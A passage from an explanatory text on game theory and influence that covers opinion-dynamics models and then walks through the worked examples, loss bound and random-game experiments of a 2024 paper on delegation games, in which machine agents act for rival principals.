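With two people, Ada's weight in this average is $\theta_A/(\theta_A+\theta_B)$, the same ratio that gives her chance of winning a Tullock contest. But here there is no penalty for being more stubborn, so she has no reason to stop below the limit. Suppose Ada starts at 10 and Ben starts at 0. With a stubbornness of 0.1 each, they end at 5.5 and 4.5. If both raise it to 0.5, they end at 7.5 and 2.5. The average is 5 either way, so neither has gained power over it, and they end further apart.

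Players may also have to divide a limited amount of stubbornness among several discussions. At the United Nations climate talks, for example, several committees meet during the same two weeks, and a delegation that speaks more often in one may have less time for another. Wang and colleagues prove that this game always has an equilibrium, though it may have several. If the network is the same in every discussion, all players spreading their stubbornness evenly is an equilibrium.

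xLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, models campaigns that compete from outside the network in work for the 2026 American Control Conference. Each campaign broadcasts a fixed view and spends a limited budget to make people give it more weight. On small networks, the campaigns concentrated on well-connected people who stood between opposing factions. On larger ones, raising every budget eventually reduced the campaigns' effect on the public below what moderate spending achieved, because they increasingly cancelled each other out. These strategies were computed on model networks, so we can't infer from them how much real campaigns would have to spend to reach that point.

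In the line of four people, Ada's and Ben's efforts to gain listeners can cancel out. If Ada also gets Dan to listen to her, so that he averages her opinion with Cleo's and Ben's, Cleo settles at 8 and Dan at 6, which raises their average from 5 to 7. If Ben then gets Cleo to listen to him, she and Dan both settle at 5. Their average is back where it started, although Ada and Ben each reach twice as many people as at first.

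*Strategic disclosure of opinions on a social network* (Grandi, Lorini and Perrussel, 2016) defines influencing power as the capacity to affect others' opinions whatever everyone else decides to do. In its model, opinions are yes or no, and people can show or hide their opinions but can't lie. People change their minds only if everyone they trust who shows an opinion disagrees with them. Suppose Ada thinks yes and Dan thinks no. If Dan trusts only Ada, she can change his mind by showing her opinion. If he also trusts Ben, who thinks no, Ben can prevent this by showing his. Even when nobody can stop Ada from changing Dan's mind, she can only bring him to the opinion she holds.

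### Machines that act for rivals

An official can take money from both sides, and a public listens to both, so Ada and Ben might expect to do better if each had an agent of their own. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal has one machine agent and the machines take all the actions. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars' objectives depend on speed and comfort. Their passengers, here called Ada and Ben, want something slightly different from those objectives. In each pair of numbers, the first is for Ada or her car.

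| Ada's car takes | Ben's car takes | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Autobahn** | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Beachfront** | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| **Beachfront** | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores more on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If Ada's car shared her preferences, it would take the beachfront road while Ben's took the autobahn. The passengers would then get 4 and 6, the best outcome for both.

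Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of *control*, between an agent and its principal, from problems of *cooperation* among the agents. They divide each into alignment, which concerns preferences, and capability, which concerns skill, and measure each of the resulting four on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Control | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another |
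| **Capability** | How close an agent comes to its best reply, on a scale from its worst reply to its best | How much of the gap between their worst equilibrium and their best joint result the agents close |

To compare preferences, we put the payoffs on a common scale. In the example, we can subtract the midpoint of each player's range, which is 3 for everyone, and divide by the largest remaining absolute value. In the order of the table, the payoffs of Ada's car become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and Ada's own become −1, 0, 1 and 0. They differ most in the third row, by 4/3. The alignment is 1 minus half that difference, or 1/3. Ben's car has an alignment of 5/6 with Ben, and the cars' alignment with each other is 1/3. Using the largest difference as the distance keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can score two sets of preferences as completely opposed when they aren't, so the general theory uses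 other distances.

Better cooperation between the cars doesn't necessarily help the passengers. The cars' equilibrium gives them a total of 6, and the most they can get is 8. Suppose they close half the gap and get 7 on average, each choosing its route partly by chance. The worked example in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* shows that the passengers' total can then be as high as 9.1 or as low as 5.5, out of a possible 10. It is high if Ada's car usually takes the beachfront road and low if Ben's usually does.

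### Full control and a bad outcome

Now suppose that Ada and Ben each have an agent with exactly their own preferences, and that it always makes its best reply. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals can still lose almost everything. Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, which could have these payoffs:

| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent cooperates** | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
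| **Ada's agent defects** | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Both agents defect, and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Neither principal could improve this by controlling their own agent better, because each agent already does what its principal would do in its place.

Even agents that want nearly the same thing can leave their principals badly off. In the *Traveller's Dilemma*, Ada's and Ben's agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both get that amount. Otherwise, the agent that named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets that number minus 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they have a strong common interest in high numbers. But if both would name 100, either could get 101 by naming 99 instead. The same reasoning applies at every number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues use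 a family of such games to show that the agents' alignment with each other can approach 1 while the principals still lose nearly everything they could have gained.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. Let $\hat w_\star$ be the highest average payoff the principals could get and $\hat w$ the average they do get. Then

$$\hat w_\star-\hat w\ \le\ \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i\hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)+r^*\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\big]+R.$$

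The first term depends on $\mathrm{IA}_i$, each agent's alignment with its principal. $n$ is the number of principals, $\hat m_i$ measures how strong principal $i$'s preferences are, and $K$ depends on how we measure distance. The square brackets contain the agents' own losses. The agents' average payoff is at best $w_\star$ and is $w_0$ in their worst equilibrium. It could fall further, to $w_\epsilon$, if they make mistakes. The agents' collective capability, $\mathrm{CC}$, reduces the loss. The factor $r^*$ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'.

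The remainder $R$ can matter because agents may trade off their payoffs differently than their principals do. Suppose two perfectly aligned agents must choose between giving Ada 1 extra point and giving Ben 5. If Ada's agent counts each of her points as ten and Ben's agent counts each of his as one, the agents' total rises by 10 if Ada gets her point but only by 5 if Ben gets his. Perfect alignment with each principal and perfect skill therefore ensure only that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

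### Experiments with random games

Sourbut and colleagues also tested how the measures affect the principals in randomly generated games. In one set, they held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth from 0 to 1. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes consistent with the four measures, and averaged the principals' payoffs over them. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment made more difference than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

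They repeated the tests with up to about 1,000 outcomes, setting the three fixed measures to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The general pattern held, but the theorem's limit on the losses became less informative in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

These results partly follow from the design. The researchers specified how capable the agents were and selected the outcomes that such agents could reach, instead of having them learn or negotiate. More capable agents were therefore bound to do better by their own standards. The tests are more useful for showing how much of that improvement reaches the principals.

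In practice, we would have to estimate the measures from behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues tried this on 100 random games with up to about 10,000 outcomes and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. To judge how capable an agent is, we need to know what else it could have achieved, and we may never see this if the agent's skill never varies.

The principals in these games can't choose what kind of agent to send, although rivals would often choose if they could. In Chicken, for example, Ada could send a car that never swerves, which would commit her as surely as throwing away her steering wheel. The car would be imperfectly aligned with her, since she would rather swerve than crash, but she would gain from this misalignment as long as Ben didn't send the same kind of car.
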